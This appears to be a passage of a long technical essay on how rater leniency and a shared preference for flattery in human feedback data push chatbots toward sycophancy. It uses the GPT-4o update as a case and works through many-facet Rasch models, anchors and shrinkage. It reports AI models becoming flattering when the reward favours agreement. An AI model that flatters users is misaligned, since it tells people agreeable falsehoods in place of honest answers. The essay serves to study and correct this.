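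In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

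Under this theory, a modest change in weights could have such a visible effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer a lead of 0.5, while users' votes give a flattering answer a lead of 1. If the votes make up 30% of the total reward, the frank answer is still ahead by 0.05. At 40%, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.1, and further training makes the model more flattering instead of less.

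OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem, and none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company decided to trust the users.

As in Meta's live test, those users probably approved because of the new answers themselves, not because of differences in leniency. The contribution of the thumbs votes to training is harder to judge, because OpenAI changed several things at once, gave no figures for the separate effects and called its explanation an early assessment. Correcting each user's votes for leniency might have removed some distortion, but would have left in place whatever preference for agreement most users shared.

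## The many-facet Rasch model and its use on ratings of AI output

Before correcting ratings for leniency, a developer has to estimate how lenient each rater is. Examination researchers often do this with the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989. It extends Georg Rasch's earlier model, in which a person's chance of answering a test question correctly depends only on their ability minus the question's difficulty. Linacre's version adds the rater's severity. A facet is anything that systematically affects the score, such as the piece of work, the criterion or the rater.

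### How the model splits a rating

Suppose raters score chatbot answers for usefulness, giving 0 for useless, 1 for fairly useful and 2 for very useful. The model describes each step up this scale separately:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. The left side is the log-odds of a score of k rather than k−1, so every term on the right is in logits.

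Quality is a property of the answer, and it is what the developer wants to know. Criterion difficulty accounts for differences between criteria, since raters may give top marks more readily for clarity than for usefulness. Severity is a property of the rater and stays the same for every answer that rater sees. Each step between two scores has a threshold, which is high if raters in general are reluctant to take that step, for example from 1 to 2.

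Suppose the frank answer about the bakery plan has a quality of 1.0, usefulness has a difficulty of 0.2, and the thresholds are −1 for the step from 0 to 1 and +1 for the step from 1 to 2. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.8, quality minus difficulty minus severity is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.6. Subtracting each threshold gives log-odds of 2.6 for the first step and 0.6 for the second.

A score of 1 is then e^2.6, or about 13.5, times as likely as a score of 0. A score of 2 is e^(2.6 + 0.6), or about 24.5, times as likely as a score of 0. Dividing 1, 13.5 and 24.5 by their total of 39 gives the probabilities in the first row of the table. The expected score is the average score this rater would give many answers of the same quality.

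| Rater's severity | Chance of a 0 | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 (lenient) | 2.6% | 34.5% | 62.9% | 1.60 |
| 0 (average) | 8.3% | 50.4% | 41.3% | 1.33 |
| +0.8 (severe) | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% | 1.00 |

The same answer receives 1.60 from one rater and 1.00 from another. For an excellent answer with a quality of 3.0, the gap would shrink from 0.60 to 0.22, because both raters would usually give it a 2. A developer who subtracted a fixed amount from the lenient rater's scores would therefore overcorrect the scores of the best answers. The model avoids this by correcting for leniency in logits, which have no upper or lower limit.

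### Estimating raters and answers together

In practice nobody knows the qualities or the severities in advance, so the software estimates them all together. Linacre explains the principle in Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*. The best estimates are those for which the expected total equals the actual total for each rater, piece of work and criterion. If a rater's actual total is lower than expected, the program raises its estimate of that rater's severity. This changes the answers' expected totals, so the program adjusts its estimates of their quality too, and it repeats the process until the totals match. It uses only the ratings that exist, without filling in missing ones.

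Thomas Eckes analyzes a real case in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). Eighteen raters marked essays for a German-language exam on three criteria, using a four-level scale from 2 to 5. They had trained extensively, yet their severities ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits. Two of them had almost identical raw averages, 3.48 and 3.45. The model nevertheless estimated that the second was almost 3 logits more severe (1.83 against −1.02), because the first had marked weaker essays.

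The model can separate severity from quality only if the raters' work overlaps, which is called a linked design. In the German exam, one rater marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Without that rater, the panel would have split into three groups with no essays in common, and nobody could have compared severities between the groups.

A developer who sends different batches of answers to two vendors has the same problem. Including some of the same answers in both batches would let the model separate rater strictness from answer quality. Raters can also be linked indirectly, as when Ruth and Omar share some answers and Omar and Ines share others. More shared answers make the estimates more precise.

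When every rater scores every item, correcting for rater severity makes little difference. In *Too Late to Prune*, a 2026 study of creative work by teams with and without AI, four raters scored all 148 submissions. Their average scores ranged from 3.05 for the harshest rater to 5.36 for the most generous. Correcting for this left the teams' scores unchanged, because the same four raters had scored every team. The raters still ranked the teams quite differently, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.55, and a severity correction cannot reduce that kind of disagreement.

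### Why the average severity is zero

Adding 1 logit to the quality of every answer and the severity of every rater leaves the model's predictions unchanged, because they depend only on quality minus severity. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the ratings alone whether a harsh panel marked excellent answers or a generous panel marked mediocre ones.

Analysts have to fix the scale somewhere to get a single solution. Eckes sets the average severity, the average criterion difficulty and the sum of the thresholds to zero. As with Lunz's medical examiners, this is only a convention, and the panel as a whole may still be too generous.

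Once the scale is fixed, the analyst can calculate an adjusted score for each piece of work, which is the score expected from a rater of average severity. The frank bakery answer's adjusted score is 1.33, shown in the middle row of the table. In the Council of Europe example, one candidate's raw average was 4.33, which rounds down to the second-highest level, but the adjusted score was 4.84, enough for the highest. The psychometric proposal would train the reward model on adjusted scores like these.

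### Ratings that do not fit

The model also predicts how much a rater's scores should vary. If the lenient rater in the worked example gave the frank answer a 0, that score would be 1.60 points lower than expected. The predicted standard deviation for this rater and answer is 0.54, so the 0 would be about 3 standard deviations below the expected score. Analysts usually treat a difference of more than 2 standard deviations as unexpected.

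Two statistics, outfit and infit, summarise these surprises for each rater. Outfit is the average of the squared deviations, measured in standard deviations, so a few very strange scores can raise it. Infit gives more weight to ratings where the model predicts more variation, so it is better at detecting many smaller surprises. Both should be close to 1. Higher values suggest erratic scoring, and lower values often suggest centrality. Linacre accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, while other analysts prefer roughly 0.7 to 1.3.

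When ratings do not fit the model, most statisticians would look for a model that describes the data better, whereas Rasch analysts keep the model and question the data. Linacre says that ratings that do not fit give "a distorted picture" of what the test is meant to measure. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to ratings of hate speech, takes a milder position and treats poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept.

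The milder position seems safer for chatbot ratings. A rater with a high outfit may be clicking carelessly, or may be the only person who asked where the 400 customers a day would come from. Automatically dropping raters with poor fit would remove both, so an analyst should read some of the surprising ratings before deciding whether to drop someone.

### Consistency, scale use and drift

In its simplest form, the model assumes that raters differ only in severity. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, allow them to differ in two further ways. Each rater has personal thresholds, which can describe someone like Omar, who avoids the ends of the scale. His thresholds would be far apart, so that a middling score remains the most likely one for a wide range of answers. Each rater also has a consistency parameter, which multiplies the rest of the formula:

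log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = consistency × (quality − difficulty − severity − the rater's own threshold_k)

(The full version also has a parameter for how well each task separates good work from poor.)

If two answers have qualities of 1 and −1, difficulty and severity are zero, and the thresholds are the same as before, a rater with a consistency of 1 would give them expected scores of 1.40 and 0.60. At a consistency of 0.5, the expected scores are closer together, at 1.27 and 0.73, because the rater's scoring is more random. The model therefore gives more weight to scores from consistent raters when it estimates quality, whereas Linacre's model gives every rater's scores the same weight.

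If ratings fit a true Rasch model, the comparison between two answers does not depend on which raters scored them. Eckes points out that models made more flexible by a parameter of this kind lose that property. They also require estimating more parameters from the same data.

The gain in accuracy can be modest. Uto and Ueno simulated panels of ten raters and corrupted the scores of six, making half of those raters' scores random and pushing many into just two categories. Their model's estimates of ability correlated at 0.98 with the true values. A version with personal thresholds but no consistency parameter reached 0.95, which would be good enough for many purposes.

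They also tried the model on real essays, with ten raters told to behave in particular ways. The model correctly identified the two who were told to be strict, the one told to be lenient and the four told to overuse certain scores. It did not identify the three who spent no more than 15 seconds on each essay, whose consistency was not low. A developer hoping to catch hurried raters this way might miss them, though a quick reading may have been enough to judge these essays.

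Raters can also change while they work. In the Council of Europe chapter, Eckes relays Linacre's suggestion to treat a retrained rater as two different people, one before retraining and one after. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, model changes from one rating to the next by letting a rater's severity depend on the quality of the previous piece of work. If this effect is 0.3 for a rater, that rater will be 0.6 logits harsher on average after an answer with a quality of 2.0 than after one with a quality of 0. A negative effect would make the rater more generous after good work.

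The same model can account for raters getting better at telling good work from bad as they warm up and worse as they tire. To use it, a developer has to record the order in which each person rated the answers. Showing answers in a random order is an easier precaution. One answer can still influence the rating of the next, but random ordering prevents this from systematically favoring flattering answers or frank ones.

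### Severity in reviews of AI systems

Researchers have started to use these models on ratings of AI output. *VetScore* (2026) uses a version with separate thresholds for each rater to combine several people's judgements of the potential harm of individual claims in AI answers about animal health. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one model to people's ratings of summaries and another to ratings by language models.

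Differences between raters can be much larger than the changes a developer is trying to measure. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers scored an AI agent's work in two-week batches. Differences between batches, which would include any improvement in the agent, explained 1.4% of the variance in scores. Batch and reviewer identity together explained 16.2%. A rise in the average score from one batch to the next could easily be due to a change of reviewers.

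The reviewers' severity also depended on what they were judging. They differed on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all on whether something had happened, such as whether the video froze. A single correction for each reviewer would alter the scores for frozen videos even though the reviewers agreed about them. So each reviewer's severity has to be estimated separately for different groups of questions.

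This probably applies to sycophancy too. Whether praise is excessive is a matter of degree, unlike whether an answer names the right capital of Australia. If raters score both, a rater's severity on praise may be a poor predictor of their severity on accuracy.

*Reliability of AI Agents* recommends giving part of every batch to two raters and having at least one rater work on every batch. This linked design would cost far less than having every rater rate everything.

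### A re-analysis of OpenAI's summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) contains the most direct test of the correction on AI output. It uses scores that OpenAI collected for an early study of RLHF. Fifteen trained raters read summaries of news articles and scored them from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several kinds of language model, human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. The dataset contains 6,312 ratings.

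At least two people had scored 371 of the summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.31 for coherence, 0.50 for accuracy and in between for the other two criteria. These figures make agreement look worse than it was, because the raters gave so many 7s that they would often have agreed by chance. For accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

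In the many-facet model, three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale much more than the others.

Correcting for these differences changed the ranking. On the raw averages, the best language model was T5, a large model trained to imitate example summaries. Another imitation-trained model came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above T5 and even above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say the larger of the two rose because severe raters, including Rater 10, had scored it.

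If this is right, raw scores could lead a developer to choose the wrong model. There are several reasons to be cautious, though.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each of the 19 systems after failing to get estimates from a single model that included the system as a facet. Each system's scale therefore has its own zero point, and these zero points may not match.

Suppose three raters have severities of −1, 0 and 1, and two systems produce equally good summaries. The lenient and average raters score the first system, and the average and severe raters score the second. If the analyst fits the model to each system separately and sets the average severity to zero each time, the first system's summaries will appear half a logit better than they are and the second's half a logit worse. The first system then seems a full logit better only because its raters were more lenient,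 which is the error the correction should remove.

The zero points would match if the same people had scored every system in the same proportions. This may be roughly true, since most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. But then a severe rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount, as in the study of creative teams, and correcting for severity should hardly have changed the ranking. The large change that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found would then have to come from something else, such as the less balanced part of the data, Rater 10's unusual use of the scale, or noise.

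Noise is a serious possibility because many summaries had only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish consider the raters sufficiently linked, partly because different people scored summaries of the same articles. But when the model is fitted separately to each system, two raters are linked only if they scored the same summary. The 371 summaries with more than one rater average about 20 per system, which is few for comparing up to 15 people. Estimates of a rater's severity also varied between systems. Raters may have treated the systems differently, but sparse data and a zero point that shifts between fits could produce the same pattern.

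Ratings on the four criteria agreed closely, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish take as support for combining the criteria into a single quality. A halo effect would also produce this agreement. Without an independent measure of the summaries' quality, we can't tell whether the new ranking is better than the old one.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the results as a "proof-of-concept rather than a definitive measurement analysis", which seems fair. They show that an analyst can estimate rater severity from ratings of AI output and that the choice of analysis can affect which model looks best. They did not train a reward model on the corrected scores or measure flattery, so the work is not direct evidence on whether the correction would make a chatbot less sycophantic.

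### Disagreement that may not be error

Calling a rater severe implies that the rater departs from a right answer. Many researchers who study the safety of AI output object to this implication. People from different backgrounds may disagree about what is harmful because they have different values or experiences, and a correction that pulls them all towards the average would erase disagreement the developer ought to know about.

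The DICES dataset was designed to record such differences. In one part, 104 people each judged the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and testers who were trying to provoke unsafe replies. Asian raters reported a safety problem in 39.1% of cases, White raters in 28.7% and everyone else in 33.9%. Age and gender made little difference. Only 21 of the raters were Asian and 25 were White, so a few unusual individuals could have greatly affected these figures.

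In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues fitted a many-facet model to a small sample of the DICES ratings, from five people who had all judged the same 100 conversations. The raters' severity ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits. High scores on these questions mean more harm, so a "severe" rater in the model's sense rarely reports harm and is, in everyday terms, lenient with the chatbot.

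All five raters had infit values between 0.89 and 1.16, so each applied a fairly stable standard. Yet pairs of raters gave exactly the same score only 28% to 63% of the time, depending on the pair. Niu and colleagues suggest that the differences reflect legitimate views about harm rather than errors that training should remove.

A good infit shows that a rater is consistent, but it does not establish that the differences between raters were legitimate. A rater can be consistently wrong, for example by never noticing subtle insults. To find out whether the differences were legitimate, researchers would need to ask the raters for their reasons, or check whether they still disagreed after discussing the conversations.

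Niu and colleagues also found that the six safety questions did not all measure the same thing. Ratings of misinformation and political bias were only weakly related to the overall safety rating, and a statistical model with one underlying factor fitted poorly. But the many-facet model gives each conversation only one position on one scale. If raters scored chatbot answers for both warmth and accuracy, treating the two as a single quality could similarly reward a flattering answer for its warmth, even after a perfect correction for rater severity.

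In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) object more generally to models of this family. They argue that placing everyone on a common scale reduces differences of perception to "misfit or residual error", and they propose measuring each group's ratings against an outside reference instead.

In one test, people from 30 demographic groups rated how harmful AI-generated images were on a scale from 0 to 4. Experts following written guidelines had separately labelled the images safe or unsafe. For each group, Mishra and colleagues tested whether a higher score reliably meant that an image was more likely to be unsafe, and whether the group's scores separated unsafe images from safe ones.

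Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first question when judged against the experts' ratings, but about as well as other groups on the second. Black groups did worst on both questions when judged against the other crowd raters, though they had not stood out in this way against the experts. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may have covered violations that the crowd as a whole tended to miss and that matter to historically marginalised groups.

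So which groups look like poor raters depends on whom the analyst compares them with. The many-facet model compares each rater with the rest of the panel, and in this study that comparison would have counted against Black raters. The alternative only partly avoids this problem, because someone still has to choose the reference, but it makes that choice visible.

### Separating severity from viewpoint

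Defenders of the many-facet model can reply that severity affects every answer, while a viewpoint mostly affects particular kinds of content, so an analyst can estimate both. One way to preserve viewpoints is to let each group have its own opinion of each answer:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality according to the rater's group − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold_k

The analyst then sets the average severity to zero within each group. The model removes differences in severity between members of a group but keeps the group's overall view of the answer. A developer could report the groups' results side by side or decide openly how much weight to give each group.

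This works when groups disagree about some things and not others. For example, if one group reports more harm than another in conversations about race but not in conversations about tax, no single severity number can explain the pattern. The DICES data contain some signs of this. The gaps between racial groups varied with the topic, but most of those variations were statistically borderline.

The model cannot separate severity from viewpoint when a group applies a stricter standard to everything. Suppose Asian raters were 1 logit more likely than White raters to report harm in every conversation. An analyst who sets the average severity to zero across the whole panel will treat that logit as a difference in severity and remove it. Setting the average to zero within each group instead keeps the logit as part of the group's viewpoint. Both versions fit the ratings equally well, so someone has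 to decide whether a generally lower tolerance for harm is a bias or a value.

The method also needs enough people in each group, and the groups have to judge some of the same content. If one group rates mostly medical conversations and another mostly political ones, the model cannot separate their viewpoints from the topics. With five raters, as in Niu and colleagues' sample, it could not support any reliable conclusions about groups.

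For sycophancy, the objection is weaker against correcting leniency than against correcting tastes. When Ruth adds a point to every answer, she isn't expressing a view about which answer is better, so removing the point loses very little. Ines's extra points for flattery are harder to classify. She may believe that a nervous beginner needs encouragement more than criticism, a view a developer might want to respect. Or she may not have noticed that the bakery plan depends on an unexplained figure. Her scores would be the same in both cases, so a developer couldn't use any model of the raters to distinguish them without other evidence about the answers.

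## Measuring each rater's preference for flattery, and the bias that all raters share

Correcting for severity doesn't remove the extra points Ines gives for flattery, because the basic many-facet model assigns each rater a single severity across all kinds of answers. A developer who adds a term for flattery can estimate how much more Ines favours it than the other raters do. But ratings alone can't show how much the raters as a group favour flattery, however many the developer collects.

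### Adding flattery to the model

When rater j compares answers a and b, the log-odds of choosing a are

(quality_a − quality_b) + (G + g_j) × (s_a − s_b)

Here s is how sycophantic an answer is, for example 1 for the flattering bakery answer and 0 for the frank one. G is the preference for flattery that the raters share, and g_j is rater j's deviation from it. The deviations average zero, so G is also the raters' average preference for flattery. When both answers are equally sycophantic, the second part is zero and only quality matters.

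*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses a model with this structure for other attributes, such as answer length. It extends BARP, an earlier model that ranks items from comparisons by biased evaluators. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), BARP estimated the biases of simulated evaluators, which ranged from −5 to 5, with a mean squared error below 0.3. A typical error was therefore about half a logit or less.

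For scores on a scale, the flattery term joins the terms of the many-facet model:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold_k + (G + g_j) × s

This is a form of differential rater functioning, because a rater with a positive G + g_j judges flattering answers more leniently than frank ones. We can now distinguish Ruth, who has low severity and no special preference for flattery, from Ines, who has average severity and a high g.

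Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations*, a help page for many-facet software, describes two ways to fit terms like this. The analyst can estimate quality from the basic model and report each rater's departures separately, which diagnoses the problem but leaves the quality estimates unchanged. The analyst can instead let the departures change the estimates, but then the software needs a fixed zero point for the departures.

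### Why ratings cannot reveal the shared preference

Suppose an analyst has found values for quality, G and g that fit the data. Now take any number c, add c × s to the quality of every answer, and subtract c from G. The log-odds become

(quality_a + c × s_a) − (quality_b + c × s_b) + (G − c + g_j) × (s_a − s_b)

The quality terms have gained c × (s_a − s_b), and the flattery term has lost the same amount. The total is unchanged for every pair and every rater, so the new values fit the data exactly as well as the old ones. Depending on the choice of c, flattery either makes answers better, and the raters are right to like it, or makes them worse, and the raters share a bias. The same argument applies to scores on a scale.

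The differences between raters do not have this problem. If raters j and k judge the same pair, the gap between their log-odds is (g_j − g_k) × (s_a − s_b), which depends on neither quality nor G. Ferrara and colleagues prove that judgements from a linked design determine all these differences and cannot determine only the shared level. A linked design requires each rater to judge at least one pair in which the answers differ in flattery, and chains of such pairs, shared between raters, must connect all the raters.

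Suppose three raters compare a flattering answer with a correct one many times.

| Rater | Log-odds of choosing the flattering answer | Chance of choosing it | Deviation from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 77% | +0.5 |
| Second | 0.6 | 65% | −0.1 |
| Third | 0.3 | 57% | −0.4 |
| Average | 0.7 | 67% | 0 |

The model can remove the three deviations, which sets every rater's log-odds to 0.7, but the corrected data still favour the flattering answer 67% of the time. Suppose the developer learns from outside the panel that the true log-odds are −1.0, so an unbiased rater would choose the flattering answer 27% of the time. With a difference of 1 in s, the shared preference G is 0.7 − (−1.0) = 1.7, which is more than three times as large as the biggest deviation.

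Correcting raters towards their average can even add bias to unbiased scores. In the earlier table of scores, Ines added two points for flattery and the other two raters added none, an average of 0.67. An analyst with no outside information would conclude that Ines is 1.33 points too generous to flattery, and that Ruth and Omar are each 0.67 points too hard on it. The correction would improve Ines's scores, but it would add 0.67 points to Ruth's and Omar's unbiased scores for flattering answers.

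Other models of crowd labels have a similar weakness. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan et al., 2026) estimates the correct labels and the annotators' abilities together, without an answer key. In the simpler versions, reversing every label and treating the able annotators as the unable ones fits the data equally well. The paper deals with this by starting from the majority vote, which worked on most of its six datasets when the results were checked against known answers. But if most raters prefer flattering answers, starting from the majority vote would make the honest minority look incompetent.

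### What removing individual differences achieves

If the three raters supply equal numbers of labels, removing their deviations changes little because their differences already average out. The flattering answer wins 66% of comparisons before the correction and 67% after it. The small rise comes from averaging log-odds instead of percentages.

The correction helps when one rater supplies most of the labels. Suppose the first rater supplies 80% of them and the others 10% each. The flattering answer then wins 74% of the raw comparisons, a lead of 1.03 logits, and the correction reduces that lead to 0.7 logits. The next table uses the earlier amplification formula to show how training with each lead would affect a model that initially flatters 30% of the time.

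| Labels used for training | Flattering answer's lead | Flattery after weak training (β = 1) | Flattery after stronger training (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.03 | 55% | 99% |
| Individual deviations removed | 0.70 | 46% | 93% |
| Shared preference removed as well | −1.00 | 14% | 0.3% |

Removing the deviations slows the growth of flattery, but the model still ends up flattering nearly everyone if training is strong enough.

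Correcting for individual differences can do better if the busiest rater is unusual. Suppose the first rater still has log-odds of 1.2 and supplies 80% of the labels, but the other two have log-odds of −0.6 and −0.9. The flattering answer wins 68% of the raw comparisons. The average of the three log-odds is −0.1, so after the correction the flattering answer wins just under half, and training pushes the model slightly towards the correct answer. A developer could get much of this benefit more simply by limiting how many labels any one person supplies.

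### Finding the shared preference with anchors

To estimate G, a developer needs anchor items, which are answers or pairs whose correct judgement is known independently of the raters. Three kinds seem practical.

Questions with checkable answers are the easiest to collect. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the reply that agrees is worse than the one that names Canberra. But this gives only the direction of the quality gap. In the example with three raters, the developer can infer that G is above 0.7 because the correct answer is better, but not whether it is 0.8 or 3. That may be enough to show that the raters share a bias, but not to subtract the bias accurately.

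Expert labels can supply the missing number. If experts with time and good sources choose the flattering answer 27% of the time, their log-odds are −1.0 and the panel's G is 1.7. This assumes that the experts have no preference for flattery. If their preference were 0.3, the true log-odds would be −1.3 and the panel's G would be 2.0. Experts may also choose less randomly than crowd workers, which moves their log-odds further from zero for the same gap in quality. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgements from unbiased annotators to determine the shared level, but leave this to future work.

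A developer can also include pairs that differ only in flattery, like the rewritten answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. If the flattery doesn't change an answer's quality, the quality terms cancel and each rater's log-odds equal G + g_j. The majority in that experiment chose the flattering version about half the time, which would put G near zero for answers of that kind. But someone has to judge how the flattery affects quality. If unwarranted flattery lowers an answer's quality by half a logit, the same result means G is about 0.5. For a nervous beginner, a kind sentence might raise the quality instead.

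Anchors based on facts also need a neutral version of each prompt, in which the user states no belief. A rater who thinks Australia's capital is Sydney would choose that answer whether or not the user had stated that belief. Without the neutral version, this mistake would look like a preference for flattery.

Anchors have to resemble the answers the developer wants to correct. In the public data described earlier, the preference for agreement was strong in some subjects and absent or reversed in others, so G varies by subject. A value measured on questions about capital cities may be wrong for business plans, where expert labels would be more useful than facts.

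Some developers may prefer to limit G by assumption. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers on explicit criteria. It was trained on preferences from the language model Gemma, which was guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. A second version of the reward model did not allow positive weights on undesirable behaviour. Such a constraint would usually turn a positive weight into zero, so flattery would stop earning a reward but would not necessarily be penalised.

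### A worked case from hate speech

*Rating the Raters*, by Pratik Sachdeva and Nathan Boudol, is the clearest use of these extra terms on language models. They tested nine language models as raters of social media comments from a collection that 11,143 people had already rated, using ten questions on matters ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings, then estimated how the language models differed from the human raters.

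They first gave each model a single severity. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. They then let each model's severity vary with the group a comment was about, using 5,990 comments and 14 groups. The added term is the same kind as the one for flattery, with the comment's target in place of s. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, the model's severity differed significantly from its usual level. Chance would produce about 6 such differences at the 5% level, or 13 at the 10% level.

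All nine models had a lower threshold for rating comments about Muslims as hateful than their overall severity predicted, and generally a higher one for comments about gay people. Each model's severity also varied with the question, with significant departures from the expected level in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. All nine models were more likely than expected to answer yes to the overall question of whether a comment was hate speech.

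Comparing the nine models with human ratings made their shared departures visible. If the analysis had instead compared the models with one another and set the average departure for each group to zero, about half would have seemed too quick to see hatred of Muslims and the rest too slow, although all nine differed from the human ratings in the same direction.

The anchor is also limited because it shows only how the models differ from the human panel, which may have had biases of its own. A human panel would be an especially poor anchor for sycophancy, because the developer wants to correct human preferences.

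### Scoring how flattering an answer is

All of this depends on s, which someone has to assign. A simple method is to mark each answer as sycophantic or not. The marker needs to know whether the user was right, because *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that raters' preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate. If s counted every kind of agreement, G would include this legitimate preference, and removing it would teach the model to be contrary.

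A yes-or-no s seems safer than a detailed scale because people find sycophancy hard to grade. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, five raters agreed moderately on whether an answer was sycophantic but poorly on how sycophantic it was. However, the raters graded only 73 answers and were not independent of the author.

The same audit tested a language model as the grader. The grader never called an honest answer sycophantic, but it missed 3 of the 9 sycophantic ones. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 7% to 70%. A missed answer gets an s of 0, so the model of the raters attributes any preference for it to quality, and the correction leaves that preference in the data.

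Sycophancy also takes several forms. A single s for agreement would not measure Ines's liking for praise, so the model may need separate terms for agreement, praise and validation, each with its own G and g. Ferrara and colleagues showed the risk of leaving one out in an experiment with simulated raters who preferred two attributes. In one test, the correction covered only the first attribute. It removed only 28% of the increase in that attribute, and the trained model kept almost all of its preference for the second.

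Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias from a reward can push training towards another that is correlated with it. In one experiment, a penalty on length shortened a model's answers as intended but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They also found that length and sycophancy were linked in language models' answers. A developer who corrects for flattery should therefore check what else has changed in the trained model, as well as whether the reward model still predicts raters' choices.

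### How many judgements each rater needs

Only pairs in which one answer is more flattering than the other are informative about a rater's preference for flattery. If a rater's choices on such pairs are fairly evenly divided, n pairs give a standard error of about 2/√n logits. With 25 pairs the standard error is 0.4, about as large as the deviations in the example, so one rater's estimate would be nearly useless by itself.

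Statisticians handle this with shrinkage, which moves each person's estimate towards the group average when there is little data behind it. The weight on the person's own data is

τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the true variance between raters and V is the squared standard error of that person's estimate. The table assumes that raters' true deviations have a standard deviation of 0.4 logits.

| Informative pairs per rater | Standard error | Weight on the rater's own data |
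|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.82 | 19% |
| 25 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 94% |

Shrinkage also helps with a rater who always chooses the flattering answer. Without it, the best-fitting preference for that rater is infinite.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested the method on leniency instead of flattery, using 0 to 100 scores from 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset who each gave at least six ratings. Giving each person an individual baseline and slope reduced the error in predicting new scores by 7.0%, and adding shrinkage increased the reduction to 8.6%. The reward model still ranked 68.3% of pairs correctly. Raj proves that this share could not have changed, because shifting a person's scale or stretching it by a positive factor keeps the answers in the same order. A correction for leniency can therefore improve score predictions without changing which answers rank higher.

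About 100 informative pairs per rater seems like a reasonable target. In hh-rlhf, exactly one answer agreed inappropriately in about 15% of pairs, so a rater would need to judge around 660 ordinary pairs to supply 100 informative ones. Planted pairs would require far fewer judgments. A developer could mix a few into each day's work, which would also reveal changes in the rater's preference over time.

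Few public datasets would allow this analysis. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of raters, reports that no two people rate the same item in PRISM, and that HelpSteer2 was released with combined scores and no rater identities. MultiPref is more suitable because two crowd workers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. Its 227 raters average about 136 judgements each, excluding ties. If inappropriate agreement is as common there as in hh-rlhf, each rater would have about 20 informative pairs, enough to estimate how much raters vary overall but too few to say much about most individuals.

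### Errors that raters share because of their work

Raters may share a bias because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful work could change what raters prefer. A rater who has spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference ratings.

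Their arithmetic shows why adding raters would not remove such a bias. Suppose a fifth of the judgements come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points. The average chance of choosing that answer then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, however many raters there are. This lead of 0.12 logits is small, but training with a β of 10 would multiply the odds of a validating answer by about 3.3.

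Correlation between raters reduces the information in their judgements, by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ for groups of n raters with a correlation of ρ within each group. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, and no one has measured the correlation among preference raters. The correlation does not change the size of the bias, but an analyst who ignores it would be far too confident in an estimate of G.

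If strain affects only one vendor's staff, giving some of the same pairs to another vendor would reveal the difference. If it affects everyone, it becomes part of G, and only an anchor can reveal it.

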